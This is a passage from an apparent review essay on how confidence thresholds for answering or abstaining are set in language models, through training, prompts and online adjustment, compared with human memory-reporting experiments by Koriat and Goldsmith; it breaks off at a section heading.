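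Wu and colleagues blamed the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found a more specific cause in the arithmetic of the training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization. The method takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a model gives four responses to a question, two wrong and two abstaining:

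- With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0. The average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the adjusted rewards are −1, −1, +1 and +1.
- With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9, −9, 0 and 0. The average is −4.5 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the adjusted rewards are again −1, −1, +1 and +1.

The penalty cancels out in any group with exactly two different rewards, and the model learns nothing from a group with only one. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and He and colleagues found that these groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. The designers set the penalty at 9, but most of the training would have been the same with a penalty of 1.

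He and colleagues removed the division. They also shrank all three payoffs by a common factor at high targets, which keeps large penalties from destabilising training without changing the ideal cut-off. Their 4-billion-parameter model then responded to the stated target. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9 across eight benchmarks, abstention rose from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on the answered questions rose from about 68% to 81%. In a test on competition mathematics with finely spaced targets, the model still responded at 0.95, although the training targets went no higher than 0.90.

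An accuracy of 81% is still short of a 90% target. On a set of short factual questions to which the model knew few answers, its accuracy was an average of 38 percentage points below the target. The target influences how cautious the model is, but does not ensure that it reaches the stated accuracy.

These results complicate the claim that designers simply choose the payoff instead of the threshold. Dividing by the standard deviation was a technical decision meant to keep training efficient, but it also weakened the penalty's effect on the threshold. A trained threshold can therefore depend on choices made without considering how cautious the system should be.

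### Training the confidence and writing the threshold

Wu and colleagues had better results when they took the threshold out of the prompt. They trained the model to state a confidence, c, with each answer, and ordinary software then compared c with whatever threshold the user wanted. To find a suitable reward, they imagined applying every threshold between 0 and 1 to the stated confidence and averaged the payoffs. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average comes to

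2cv − c², which equals v − (c − v)².

The first term on the right rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the squared gap between the confidence and the result, known as the Brier score. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward for stating confidence c is 1.4c − c². That is 0.49 when c is 0.7 but only 0.45 when c is 0.9 or 0.5, so the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence is accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, also train models on correctness combined with a Brier score.

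On a set of hard mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues measured how much abstention improved the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds. Their 4-billion-parameter model gained 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, while the much larger GPT-5 gained 0.207. The small model was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though this doesn't mean it was right more often.

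In this arrangement, training shapes the monitoring but not the threshold, which remains a written number that the user can quickly change. Small changes may have no effect, however. When He and colleagues examined a model trained with Damani and colleagues' method, its stated confidence varied only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 would have led to identical decisions.

CARE, a training method from *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is harder to classify. Its designers choose an acceptable risk. Throughout training, the method uses the model's current answers to estimate the threshold at which the model could answer the most questions within that risk. It then rewards right answers with confidence above the threshold and wrong answers with confidence below it, and penalises the reverse. The threshold and the model's confidence therefore affect each other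 as training proceeds. The designers choose the risk and the procedure, but each value of the threshold depends on what the model can do at the time.

### Adjusting the threshold in use

So far the threshold has stopped moving once training ends. The self-revising program from the opening example goes on adjusting it. In a simple version, the designers choose a target error rate of 0.1 and a step size of 0.01, and after every answer the program applies the rule

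new threshold = old threshold + 0.01 × (e − 0.1),

where e is 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. An error raises the threshold by 0.009 and a success lowers it by 0.001. Abstentions leave it alone. In 100 answers with 10 errors, the program raises the threshold by 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 and lowers it by 90 × 0.001 = 0.09, so it ends where it began. With 20 errors it would end 0.10 higher, and with 5 errors it would end 0.05 lower.

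The rule also limits the total number of errors. After n answers, the threshold has moved by 0.01 × (errors − 0.1n). Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the program answers only while the threshold is below 1. The threshold starts at 0.8 and each error raises it by 0.009, so it can rise by at most 0.209 in total. The errors can therefore exceed a tenth of the answers by less than 21. In its first 1,000 answers, the program will make at most 120 errors, however hard the questions are and however bad its confidence. Unlike Dong and Shinnou's guarantee, this one does not require later questions to resemble earlier ones.

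The tax program would benefit from this rule. Before the law changed, 10% of its answers were wrong, so the rule would have kept its threshold at 0.8 on average. Afterwards, 25% were wrong. At that rate, the threshold rises by an average of 0.0015 per answer. If confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the threshold reaches 1 after about 130 answers, which is less than two days' work. The program then stops answering and scores 0 a week instead of −175, without an engineer having to notice the problem.

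However, a program that never answers gets no more feedback, so its threshold will stay at 1 even after the engineers have given it the new tax code. *KARL* describes the same problem in training, where a model that always abstains has nothing left to learn from. The designers could make the threshold fall slowly during long periods without answers, or have the program answer occasional test questions, but they would have to think of this themselves.

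Designers also have to choose the three parts of the rule. The step size sets how fast the program reacts. With a step of 0.1, a single error would move the threshold from 0.80 to 0.89, and the program's caution would change sharply with every unlucky error. A step of 0.001 would make the program steadier, but it would need about 1,300 answers, instead of 130, to react to the new tax law.

The rule also needs a source of information about errors. If the program counts only the errors that users complain about, and users complain about half of them, the rule will balance when 10% of answers draw complaints and 20% are wrong.

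The target can be wrong even when the signal is perfect. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 questions are easy and the program gets 99% of them right, but it gets only 30% of the other 100 right. If it answers everything, it makes 9 errors on the easy questions and 70 on the hard ones. This error rate of 7.9% is below the target, so the threshold keeps falling until the program answers all the hard questions too. With k = 4, each of those answers has an expected score of 0.3 − 4 × 0.7 = −2.5. The adjustment rule limits the average error rate, whereas under Chow's rule the program gives an answer only if that answer's expected score is above zero. A program that adjusted perfectly to the wrong target would therefore do worse than one whose designers had fixed the threshold at 0.8. The designers could add a second rule to adjust the target, but someone would have to set that rule too.

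Pesquet and Alexandre (2025), in *Towards metacognitive agents*, built a system that adjusts itself while making a decision. It views a cloud of moving dots and judges whether most are moving left or right. One part accumulates evidence for each direction, and the first total to reach a threshold decides the answer. A second part, the metacognitive module, computes confidence from the gap between the two totals. It uses this confidence to adjust both the threshold and the rate at which evidence builds up, so that the system looks longer when confidence is low. After each trial, rewards adjust the module.

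The system was confident and quick when the dots moved clearly, and less confident and slower when they were noisier. Pesquet and Alexandre describe these as first results. The results do not show that the module caused the difference, because a system with a fixed threshold would also take longer on noisy dots, as evidence would build up more slowly. The design is still closer to self-control than the tax program's rule, since confidence affects the system's own processing and not only the release of a finished answer.

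A system could also store the payoffs and calculate when to stop during each decision. Bénon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The online metacognitive control of decisions*, propose a model of this kind for people choosing between options. Its controller compares confidence, multiplied by the importance of the decision, with a penalty for further effort, and updates the comparison as confidence changes. It does not need information about how the rest of the system evaluates the options. If the decision suddenly mattered more, the controller could extend deliberation without relearning anything. A question-answering program could apply the same idea by storing k and calculating k/(1 + k) before each decision. It would adapt at once to a new penalty for errors, provided it received the new value.

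### When written and trained thresholds come apart

While conditions stay fixed, a written threshold can do everything a trained one does, as when the engineer in the opening example copied a trained threshold of 0.8 into a second program. If the trained threshold varies by topic, the engineer can write a threshold for each topic. The copy works only if the second program produces the same answers and confidence scores as the first. Mohamadi and colleagues stress that each penalty also changed how the model answered, so their models are not one model with different thresholds. Adding a strict threshold to the k = 0 model would therefore not necessarily reproduce the k = 10 model.

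The two kinds of threshold respond differently when the penalty for errors changes. An engineer can edit the constant, but a model trained for one penalty stays as cautious as it was before. The puzzle model with k = 0 scored 0.837 when errors carried no penalty and −2.36 when the penalty was 20 per error, while the k = 10 model still scored above zero at that higher penalty. He and colleagues' model can adjust to a new penalty because they trained it to treat the target as part of the question.

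A change of topic can disrupt a trained threshold in ways that are hard to predict. Wei and colleagues trained models on factual questions and then gave them school mathematics problems. The original model had solved 83.0% of these problems. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model trained with the three-way reward declined only 2.7% and solved 84.6%. Ordinary training on the same kind of examples, without any abstentions, also reduced the share solved, to 16.3%, so imitating answers to factual questions had apparently damaged the model's mathematics. The R-Tuned model got only about a quarter of its attempts right, so many of its refusals may have been sensible given its weakened ability, rather than overcautious.

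Written thresholds can fail on new topics as well. Moon compared an external threshold, which ordinary software applied to a language model's recalibrated confidence, with an instruction to reply with an answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 0.75, a version calibrated on one set of trivia questions did worse on a second set than the instruction did. Because of how the external threshold works, raising it could still never make the program answer more questions.

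Moon also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer or abstain according to the threshold in the prompt, but the model did not respond consistently to thresholds that were missing from its training. Adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A later version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered less as the threshold rose but still often failed to follow the rule it had been trained on.

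A change in how well confidence matches accuracy affects written and trained thresholds differently. Suppose a developer updates the model, and answers that used to get a confidence of 0.7 now get 0.85 without being any more accurate. A program with a written threshold of 0.8 will start releasing them. An engineer can recalibrate the scores or fit a new constant and compare it with the old one in the code. In a model with a trained threshold, the decision to abstain may not depend on that score, so recalibrating it might change nothing. The update may also have moved the threshold, since the same parameters produce the answers, the confidence and the decision to abstain. The developer would have to measure the model's behaviour again to find the current threshold.

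## What thresholds language models apply, with and without instructions

Kumaran and colleagues estimated the thresholds of four language models from their behaviour: GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They used 1,000 factual questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones, and ran an experiment in four phases:

1. The model had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded its confidence.
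2. The model saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to abstain.
3. The researchers raised or lowered Gemma's confidence from the inside and counted how often it abstained.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which the researchers varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10.

The researchers used the models' confidence from the first phase to analyse the second and fourth phases. The models could not yet abstain in the first phase, so the option to abstain cannot have influenced their confidence in that phase.

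### Reading a threshold from behaviour

In the first phase, when GPT-4o had to answer every question, it got 637 (63.7%) right. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the remaining 434 right, a small gain for so much abstention. If its confidence had perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, it could have answered 434 questions without error.

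To estimate the threshold, Kumaran and colleagues fitted the curve from the opening example with a term added for difficulty:

Pr(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β₁c + β₂d).

Here c is confidence and d is the proportion of 20 GPT-4o runs that got the question right, so easy questions have a high d. Answering and abstaining are equally likely when

c = −(β₀ + β₂d)/β₁.

For Gemma, the fit gave β₀ = 2.692, β₁ = −5.575 and β₂ = −0.837, and the average d was 0.66. The implicit threshold is (2.692 − 0.837 × 0.66)/5.575, or about 38%, so Gemma usually answered unless its confidence was quite low. GPT-4o's implicit threshold was about 77%, but its behaviour changed gradually around that level. An extra 10 points of confidence lowered its probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

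The 77% figure is rough because it depends on which variables the curve includes. The published coefficients for a curve with confidence alone give 2.746/4.871, or about 56%. A curve that also includes difficulty, the question's wording and how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question gives about 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence had about ten times as large an effect on GPT-4o's abstention as difficulty, the Wikipedia measure or any feature of the wording did. They therefore found little sign that the model was declining certain kinds of question instead of using its confidence.

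The researchers also asked each model, in a separate step, to rate how likely its earlier answer was to be right. These ratings were worse than the probability-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they still helped predict abstention in all four models after the researchers controlled for that confidence. A threshold on one confidence score therefore simplifies what the models do.

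### Changing confidence from the inside

The second phase shows only that low confidence and abstention go together. To test whether low confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. They averaged the activations over 25 questions on which Gemma was confident, did the same for 25 on which it was not, and subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations during a new question pushes Gemma towards high confidence, and subtracting it pushes Gemma towards low confidence.

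The researchers pushed Gemma towards low or high confidence on 500 other questions. It abstained on 66.5% of them under the strongest push towards low confidence, 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence, and about 28% with no push. The accuracy of its answers fell from 59.2% under the strongest low-confidence push to 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence push.

The intervention could have worked by changing Gemma's confidence or by changing the policy that turns confidence into a decision. Kumaran and colleagues estimated the change in policy by comparing how often Gemma abstained at the same level of confidence with and without the intervention. They attributed 67% of the effect to the change in confidence and 26% to the change in policy.

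The 67% may overstate the role of confidence, because the measure of confidence in this analysis includes the probability that Gemma assigned to the fifth option, abstaining. Gemma always output its most probable option, so moving probability from the fifth option to the other four is almost the same as moving from abstaining to answering. The researchers had also picked the 50 questions by comparing Gemma's confidence in its best answer with its confidence in abstaining. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an internal state controls whether Gemma abstains, but weaker evidence that this state is confidence in the answer rather than a general readiness to answer.

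### Stating the threshold in the prompt

In the fourth phase, the prompt instructed the model to silently rate, from 0 to 100, the probability that its answer was right. The model was to give its answer if the rating was above the stated threshold and output "5" if it was below. The "5" was a request for advice from an oracle, a model that could answer every question correctly.

GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it followed the number only loosely. Kumaran and colleagues summarise each model's policy by its even point, the stated threshold at which the model is as likely to answer as to abstain:

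even point = scale × confidence + shift.

A model that followed the instruction exactly would have a scale of 1 and a shift of 0, so at 80% confidence its even point would be 80%. GPT-4o had a scale of 1.80 and a shift of −97.6. At 80% confidence, its even point was

1.80 × 80 − 97.6 = 144 − 97.6 = 46.4.

If the prompt told GPT-4o to answer when it was more than 60% confident, it would therefore usually abstain at 80% confidence.

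The same equation gives the confidence GPT-4o needed to answer at each stated threshold, which is (stated threshold + 97.6)/1.80. At a stated threshold of 10%, GPT-4o needed about 60% confidence, and at 50% it needed 82%. The threshold it applied therefore rose by 22 points when the stated one rose by 40. At a stated threshold of 90%, the formula gives 104%, which means GPT-4o would usually abstain however confident it was.

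| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Implicit threshold | Scale | Shift | Even point at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 1.80 | −97.6 | 46% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 68% | 1.49 | −52.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74% | 1.05 | −8.5 | 76% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38% | 0.66 | +1.0 | 54% |

The even points in the table leave out the difficulty term, so they describe the hardest questions. On those, DeepSeek seems to have followed the instruction most closely. For a question of average difficulty, the published coefficients raise DeepSeek's even point from 76% to about 96%, which means it answered more readily than the prompt allowed. The correction makes little difference to GPT-4o's even point.

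Gemma's figures come from a reworded prompt. With the wording the other models received, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no statistically significant effect. Kumaran and colleagues then had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a stated threshold of 100%. Gemma's scale of 0.66 therefore shows how it can behave under a prompt chosen because it worked. With the original wording, a user would have had almost no control over the threshold Gemma applied.

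GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the stated threshold was 10%, as Moon points out. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model with sensible confidence should answer everything at that threshold. This makes it hard to argue that GPT-4o followed the instruction but applied it to a different confidence from the one the researchers measured. The prompt may be partly responsible for the abstentions, since it presented abstaining as a way to get advice from an oracle. Anyone offered perfect advice might prefer it to a guess, whatever the threshold.

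### How much came from the prompt

In all four models, the number stated in the instruction only partly determined the confidence level at which the model answered. It was one input to a policy that differed from model to model, and the user who typed the number did not control the rest of that policy.

The second phase supports the same conclusion. The models received the same questions and wording, but their implicit thresholds ranged from 38% to 77%. Kumaran and colleagues excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. DeepSeek abstained about twenty times as often, a difference that the prompt cannot explain because every model received it.

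However, the prompt may still largely explain how high any one model's threshold is. Kumaran and colleagues call the second phase "free abstention", but they told the models to be very careful and warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them had one. They added, "It's better to be safe than sorry." These instructions contain no number, but they encourage caution, and no phase offered abstention in neutral words. The 77% is therefore GPT-4o's threshold under a cautious prompt, and this experiment doesn't show what it would have been without one.

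Other results suggest that a model can be cautious by default and that a prompt can easily override this caution. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that GPT-5-mini declined 63.2% of factual questions when it had no instruction about abstaining. When one sentence in the prompt told it never to abstain and to make its best guess, it declined 1.5%. Its right answers rose from 16.0% to 21.8% of the questions, and its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

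Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models' thresholds differ because they reflect different penalties for errors and for needless abstentions. Setting a threshold equal to k/(1 + k) gives the implied penalty k, the number of right answers that one wrong answer cancels. GPT-4o's threshold of 77% gives a k of about 3.3, and Gemma's 38% gives about 0.6. They leave open whether training objectives, human feedback or something else produced these policies.

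Every threshold corresponds to some value of k, so the calculation does not show that the models weigh errors against abstentions at all. A departure from an instruction also does not show that a system has a preference. If a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room settles at 23, something besides the setting is affecting the temperature, but the thermostat does not prefer a warm room. If a model's threshold did come from weighing errors against abstentions, it should rise when the model is told that errors have become more harmful.

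### Raising the stakes

Mohamadi and colleagues tested 11 frontier models before training their own. In the prompt, they stated a penalty for wrong answers, allowed abstention and asked the model to maximise its expected score. The questions came from three tests, covering school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 raises the ideal confidence threshold for answering from 0.50 to 0.99, but the models almost never abstained and their rate of wrong answers hardly changed. In some cases, the models became less accurate as the penalty rose.

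Near-zero abstention would be reasonable if the models were almost certain of every answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) checks this by comparing each decision with the model's stated confidence. On the graduate science questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, models facing high penalties often answered when their stated confidence implied they should abstain, and their average scores became strongly negative. Instructing them to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made a negligible difference.

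The penalty did not substantially change the models' stated confidence or their accuracy either. An engineer could apply the ideal rule to the stated confidence with a few lines of code, and on Humanity's Last Exam this could improve the models' scores. The monitoring was therefore good enough to be useful, at least on those questions, but the models did not use it to control their own decisions.

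The results are less one-sided when the prompt includes the threshold. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes tests of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, run in February 2026 on 4,326 short factual questions. The prompt included the credit for abstaining and an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being right was below a threshold of 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9. In a further condition, the instruction was never to abstain. With one exception, abstention rose with each increase in the threshold.

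The rise in abstention was too small to prevent negative scores for any of the four models at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 (penalties of 3 and 9), so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although the models were told to answer only when they were more than 75% likely to be right. Overconfidence could explain this even if the models compared their confidence with the threshold as instructed. The rise in abstention is evidence that the threshold had some effect, but the negative scores are not enough to tell whether the models were overconfident or failed to apply the threshold.

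Stating the rule did help at the lowest of these thresholds, 0.5. With the same penalty of 1 per error in both cases, Grok 4's average score per question rose from 0.02 without the rule to 0.22 with it, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. An outside check raised the scores further, to 0.26 for Grok 4 and 0.30 for GPT-5. In this check, the model answered twice and judged whether its two answers agreed, and the program abstained if they did not.

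It is not clear why these models responded when Mohamadi and colleagues' models did not. Stating a threshold removes the need to calculate one from the penalty, but that arithmetic is probably not the main obstacle, because a small test with penalties instead of abstention credits gave similar performance. The type of question may matter more. The 4,326 questions ask about obscure facts, and a model may detect that it lacks a fact, such as a date, more easily than it detects a mistake in a chain of reasoning.

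Moon, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) found in *Answer, refuse, or guess?* that frontier models refused more multiple-choice questions as the penalty grew, though not as many as they should have. The models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. They could apparently carry out each step, but did not reliably combine the steps when doing the whole task at once.

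### The wording and the number

An instruction that gives a threshold also mentions abstaining, and the mention alone may make a model abstain more. A rise in abstention after the instruction therefore does not prove that the model is using the threshold. Moon separated the two effects in 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters), using the same threshold wording as the tests of frontier models. In half of the conditions, the prompt also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 questions.

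| | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold, while raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered it. Other wording changes also had large effects. At a threshold of 0.75, one paraphrase of the rule led to 35% abstention and another to 10%. A line that gave no threshold and only told the model to say if it did not know the answer led to 55% abstention.

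Abstention was already at 93%, so it had little room to rise. But with the extra line, four other models that Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, and the higher threshold raised those rates by at most 3.4 points.

The flat rates could still be consistent with following the instruction, since a model with less than 50% confidence on nearly every question would be right to abstain at all three thresholds. OLMo 3 may have done this. It declined 483 of the 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5, and got only 32% of those right when it had to answer them. Across the 12 versions, though, an external threshold of 0.5 on recalibrated confidence let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. The models therefore declined many questions that an engineer could have let them answer by using an external threshold.

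Moon found that, without the extra line, the models behaved in a way that the charitable reading cannot explain. If its confidence in an answer stays the same, a model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 should also decline it at any higher threshold, such as 0.9. The 12 versions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and one version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. Either the stated threshold changed how confident the models were, or they were not comparing their confidence with it consistently.

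Moon then removed the need for the models to estimate anything. Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, gave the threshold and asked whether to answer or abstain. If the probability was 70%, the model should have given the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withheld it at 0.9. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and following it perfectly scores 1, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. They did somewhat better, at 0.182, when the prompt described an unnamed quiz question instead of a real one. Some of the models used their own assessment of the answer as well as the stated probability, so a failure to compare two numbers does not fully explain the low score.

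Two of the other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold in this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to decide whether to give their own answers, with the extra line in the prompt, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. They could use the threshold when given a probability, but it had little influence on which questions they answered. In these cases the user stated a threshold but did not set the one the model applied.

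These are small models, and the frontier models did better with the same wording. Training can also strengthen the effect of a stated number, as He and colleagues showed with their 4-billion-parameter model. How far an instruction sets the threshold therefore depends on how earlier training shaped the model's response to such instructions, and the person who writes the prompt usually had no part in that training.

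## How instructions and payoffs shape human thresholds

Some examiners deduct marks for wrong answers, and a student who knows this may leave doubtful questions blank. The student did not choose the penalty, just as a language model does not choose the threshold in its prompt, but most people would still say that the student decided which questions to skip. Psychologists have measured how people turn such penalties into confidence thresholds, and how much the penalties explain the thresholds people set.

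### Deciding what to withhold

In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) modeled how people answer questions from memory when they are free to withhold an answer. The person searches memory for the best candidate answer and estimates the probability that it is right. They give the answer if this probability reaches a threshold and withhold it otherwise. The threshold depends on the payoffs, which may be explicit, as in an exam, or implicit, as for a witness under oath.

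In the end, the person makes the same comparison as the program with 0.8 in its code. But an engineer gives the program its threshold, whereas the person hears only the payoffs and has to arrive at a threshold, or at something that works like one.

Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish two results of withholding answers. Accuracy is the proportion of the given answers that are right, and quantity is the proportion of all questions that the person answers correctly. A witness who correctly names three of the five people at a scene, and nobody else, scores 100% on accuracy and 60% on quantity. Raising the threshold normally improves accuracy and reduces quantity, because some of the withheld answers would have been right. As the threshold rises, the person also loses more right answers for each wrong one avoided. If confidence is well calibrated, ten answers withheld at 30% confidence include about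 three right ones, while ten withheld at 80% include about eight.

### Losing one shekel or ten

To test the model, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first emperor of Rome. Some students had to recall the answer and others chose from five options. In the first phase, with no money at stake, both groups had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate how likely each answer was to be right.

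The students then retook the test, but could now leave questions blank without penalty. One group gained 1 shekel for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one, counted over a random sample of 15 questions. The other group gained 1 shekel for each right answer and lost 10 for each wrong one, counted over every answer they gave. By the engineer's formula, the ideal threshold is 0.50 for the first group and 0.91 for the second.

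Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's threshold by testing every confidence rating the student had used. For each rating, they counted how many of the student's decisions fitted the rule "answer at or above this level, withhold below it", and kept the rating that fitted the most decisions. The estimates averaged 0.61 in the group that lost 1 shekel per error and 0.84 in the group that lost 10. The rule fitted 92% of the students' decisions, so a simple threshold describes their behaviour well.

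| Test and loss per error | Estimated threshold | Ideal threshold | Accuracy | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 1 shekel | 0.50 | 0.50 | 76.4% | 38.0% |
| Recall, 10 shekels | 0.80 | 0.91 | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Five options, 1 shekel | 0.71 | 0.50 | 84.4% | 47.3% |
| Five options, 10 shekels | 0.88 | 0.91 | 91.1% | 43.6% |

When the students had to answer every question, they got 46.7% right on the recall test and 63.5% on the test with five options. Being free to withhold answers therefore raised accuracy greatly, even with the smaller penalty, and lowered quantity by less. The larger penalty raised accuracy further, but the gain was smaller and the loss in quantity was greater relative to that gain. The table understates this loss because the group that faced the larger penalty had also done better in the first phase. After adjusting for this, Koriat and Goldsmith found that accuracy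 was 88.7% with the larger penalty and 81.4% with the smaller one, while quantity was 39.1% and 44.6%, respectively.

The ideal threshold rises by 0.41 between the two payoff schedules, but the students' average rose by only 0.23. They erred more in how far they moved the threshold than in where they started. The recall group with the smaller penalty averaged exactly 0.50, so the overall figure of 0.61 is higher because of the students who had five options.

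These estimates are upper bounds. For a student who gave every answer rated 80% and withheld every answer rated 60%, the method returns 0.80, although any threshold between 0.60 and 0.80 would have produced the same decisions. If the true thresholds were lower, the students with the larger penalty were even further below 0.91.

Koriat and Goldsmith also promised that nobody would have to pay any losses. With a penalty of 10 shekels per error, a student needed 91% accuracy to break even, and the recall group averaged 88.1%. A student who had already lost all their winnings could risk another answer without losing money, so some of the apparent incaution may have been sensible.

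Each student faced only one of the two penalties, so the experiment shows a difference between groups, but not how much any one student's threshold would have changed if they had been told that the penalty had changed.

The larger penalty may have changed the students' confidence as well as their thresholds. Koriat and Goldsmith measured confidence in the first phase, before they offered any money. If the prospect of losing 10 shekels then made students less sure of their answers, they would have withheld more answers even with the same threshold, and the estimated threshold would have risen.

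Payoffs can affect confidence. Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025), in *Reducing cheap talk?*, paid people up to 5 cents for each accurate prediction of whether they would later recall a word. The payments raised predictions for all kinds of words and produced substantial overconfidence, but did not reliably improve resolution. These were predictions about learning rather than ratings of answers already given, but Bröder and colleagues also review experiments on confidence in decisions. In those experiments, possible gains for accurate ratings raised confidence, and possible losses reduced overconfidence somewhat.

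### When confidence is misleading

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith looked at what people do when their confidence is a poor guide. They gave 30 students a recall test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, which many people answer confidently but wrongly. For example, people often say the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. The students earned 1 shekel for each right answer and lost 1 for each wrong one.

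On the deceptive questions, the students' confidence averaged 32%, but only 12% of their answers were right. The correlation between confidence and correctness (1 is perfect) was 0.26, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary questions. The students still relied on their confidence to decide whether to answer both kinds of question. Confidence had a correlation with that decision of 0.88 for the deceptive questions and 0.95 for the ordinary ones. The estimated thresholds were 0.63 and 0.68, too close to count as different.

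Similar thresholds had very different results. When students were free to withhold answers, their accuracy rose from 28% to 75% on the ordinary questions, but only from 12% to 21% on the deceptive ones, far below the 50% they needed to break even. The deceptive questions' greater difficulty does not explain the failure, because accuracy rose from 11% to 63% on a set of non-deceptive questions that Koriat and Goldsmith put together to be equally hard.

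Goldsmith, Pansky and Koriat, in *Metacognitive Control of Memory Reporting*, describe people as relying "blindly" on their confidence, possibly because they cannot tell how good it is or have nothing better to use. The students, like the tax program after the law changed, could not tell that their confidence was misleading, but people would not normally conclude from this that somebody else was in control.

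The order of the two phases in the second experiment also affected thresholds, though it had nothing to do with the payoffs. Half of the students could withhold answers in the first phase and had to answer everything in the second, while the other half did the phases in the opposite order. The students who began by answering everything later used an average threshold of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the others. Most of the difference came from the deceptive questions. The experimenters had varied the order to check their method, without meaning to make anyone more cautious.

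### Higham's alternative

Philip Higham studied the same kind of decision with the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), an American college admissions exam. Participants lost 0.25 or 4 points for each error. If a right answer earns 1 point, the ideal confidence thresholds for answering are 0.20 and 0.80. A blind guess on a question with five options is right 20% of the time, so candidates facing the smaller penalty gain nothing by leaving a blank. Goldsmith and colleagues count Higham's study among several in which people set stricter thresholds when accuracy mattered more.

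Higham analysed the results with signal-detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how ready they are to report one of them. In a memory test, the two things are usually studied items and new ones. In Higham's version, known as type 2, they are the person's own right and wrong answers. Confidence in each kind of answer follows a bell-shaped distribution, with right answers higher on average, and the person gives the answers whose confidence is above some threshold.

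In Koriat and Goldsmith's recall test, students who had to answer all 60 questions got about 28 right and 32 wrong. When they could withhold answers and faced the smaller penalty, they gave about 30 answers, 23 right and 7 wrong. That was about four-fifths of their right answers and a fifth of their wrong ones. The theory converts two such proportions into one measure of how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones and another of how cautious the person is. Calculating the proportions requires knowing what participants would have answered where they left blanks, so Higham also collected their best guesses for those questions.

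Higham argued that this approach shows things about how people regulate accuracy that Koriat and Goldsmith's does not. The usual penalty of 0.25 makes sense if a candidate either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Higham's confidence data did not fit that all-or-none assumption, and he concluded that two overlapping bell curves of equal width describe SAT performance better.

In their reply, Goldsmith and colleagues object that signal-detection theory assumes people act on their confidence, so it cannot reveal when they fail to. They instead measure how strongly people's confidence guides their actions, which they call control sensitivity. It is very high in most adults, but studies they review found it lower in people with schizophrenia and, less consistently, in older adults. It also tends to be higher in people who do better on tests of executive function, the abilities used in planning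 and self-regulation.

This disagreement affects what an estimated threshold means. If a person's decisions have little to do with confidence, a curve fitted to them may still give a threshold such as 0.7, but the person would not have been using one. A similar doubt arose about the small language models that declined some questions when the threshold was 0.5 but answered them when it was 0.9.

### Different people, same payoffs

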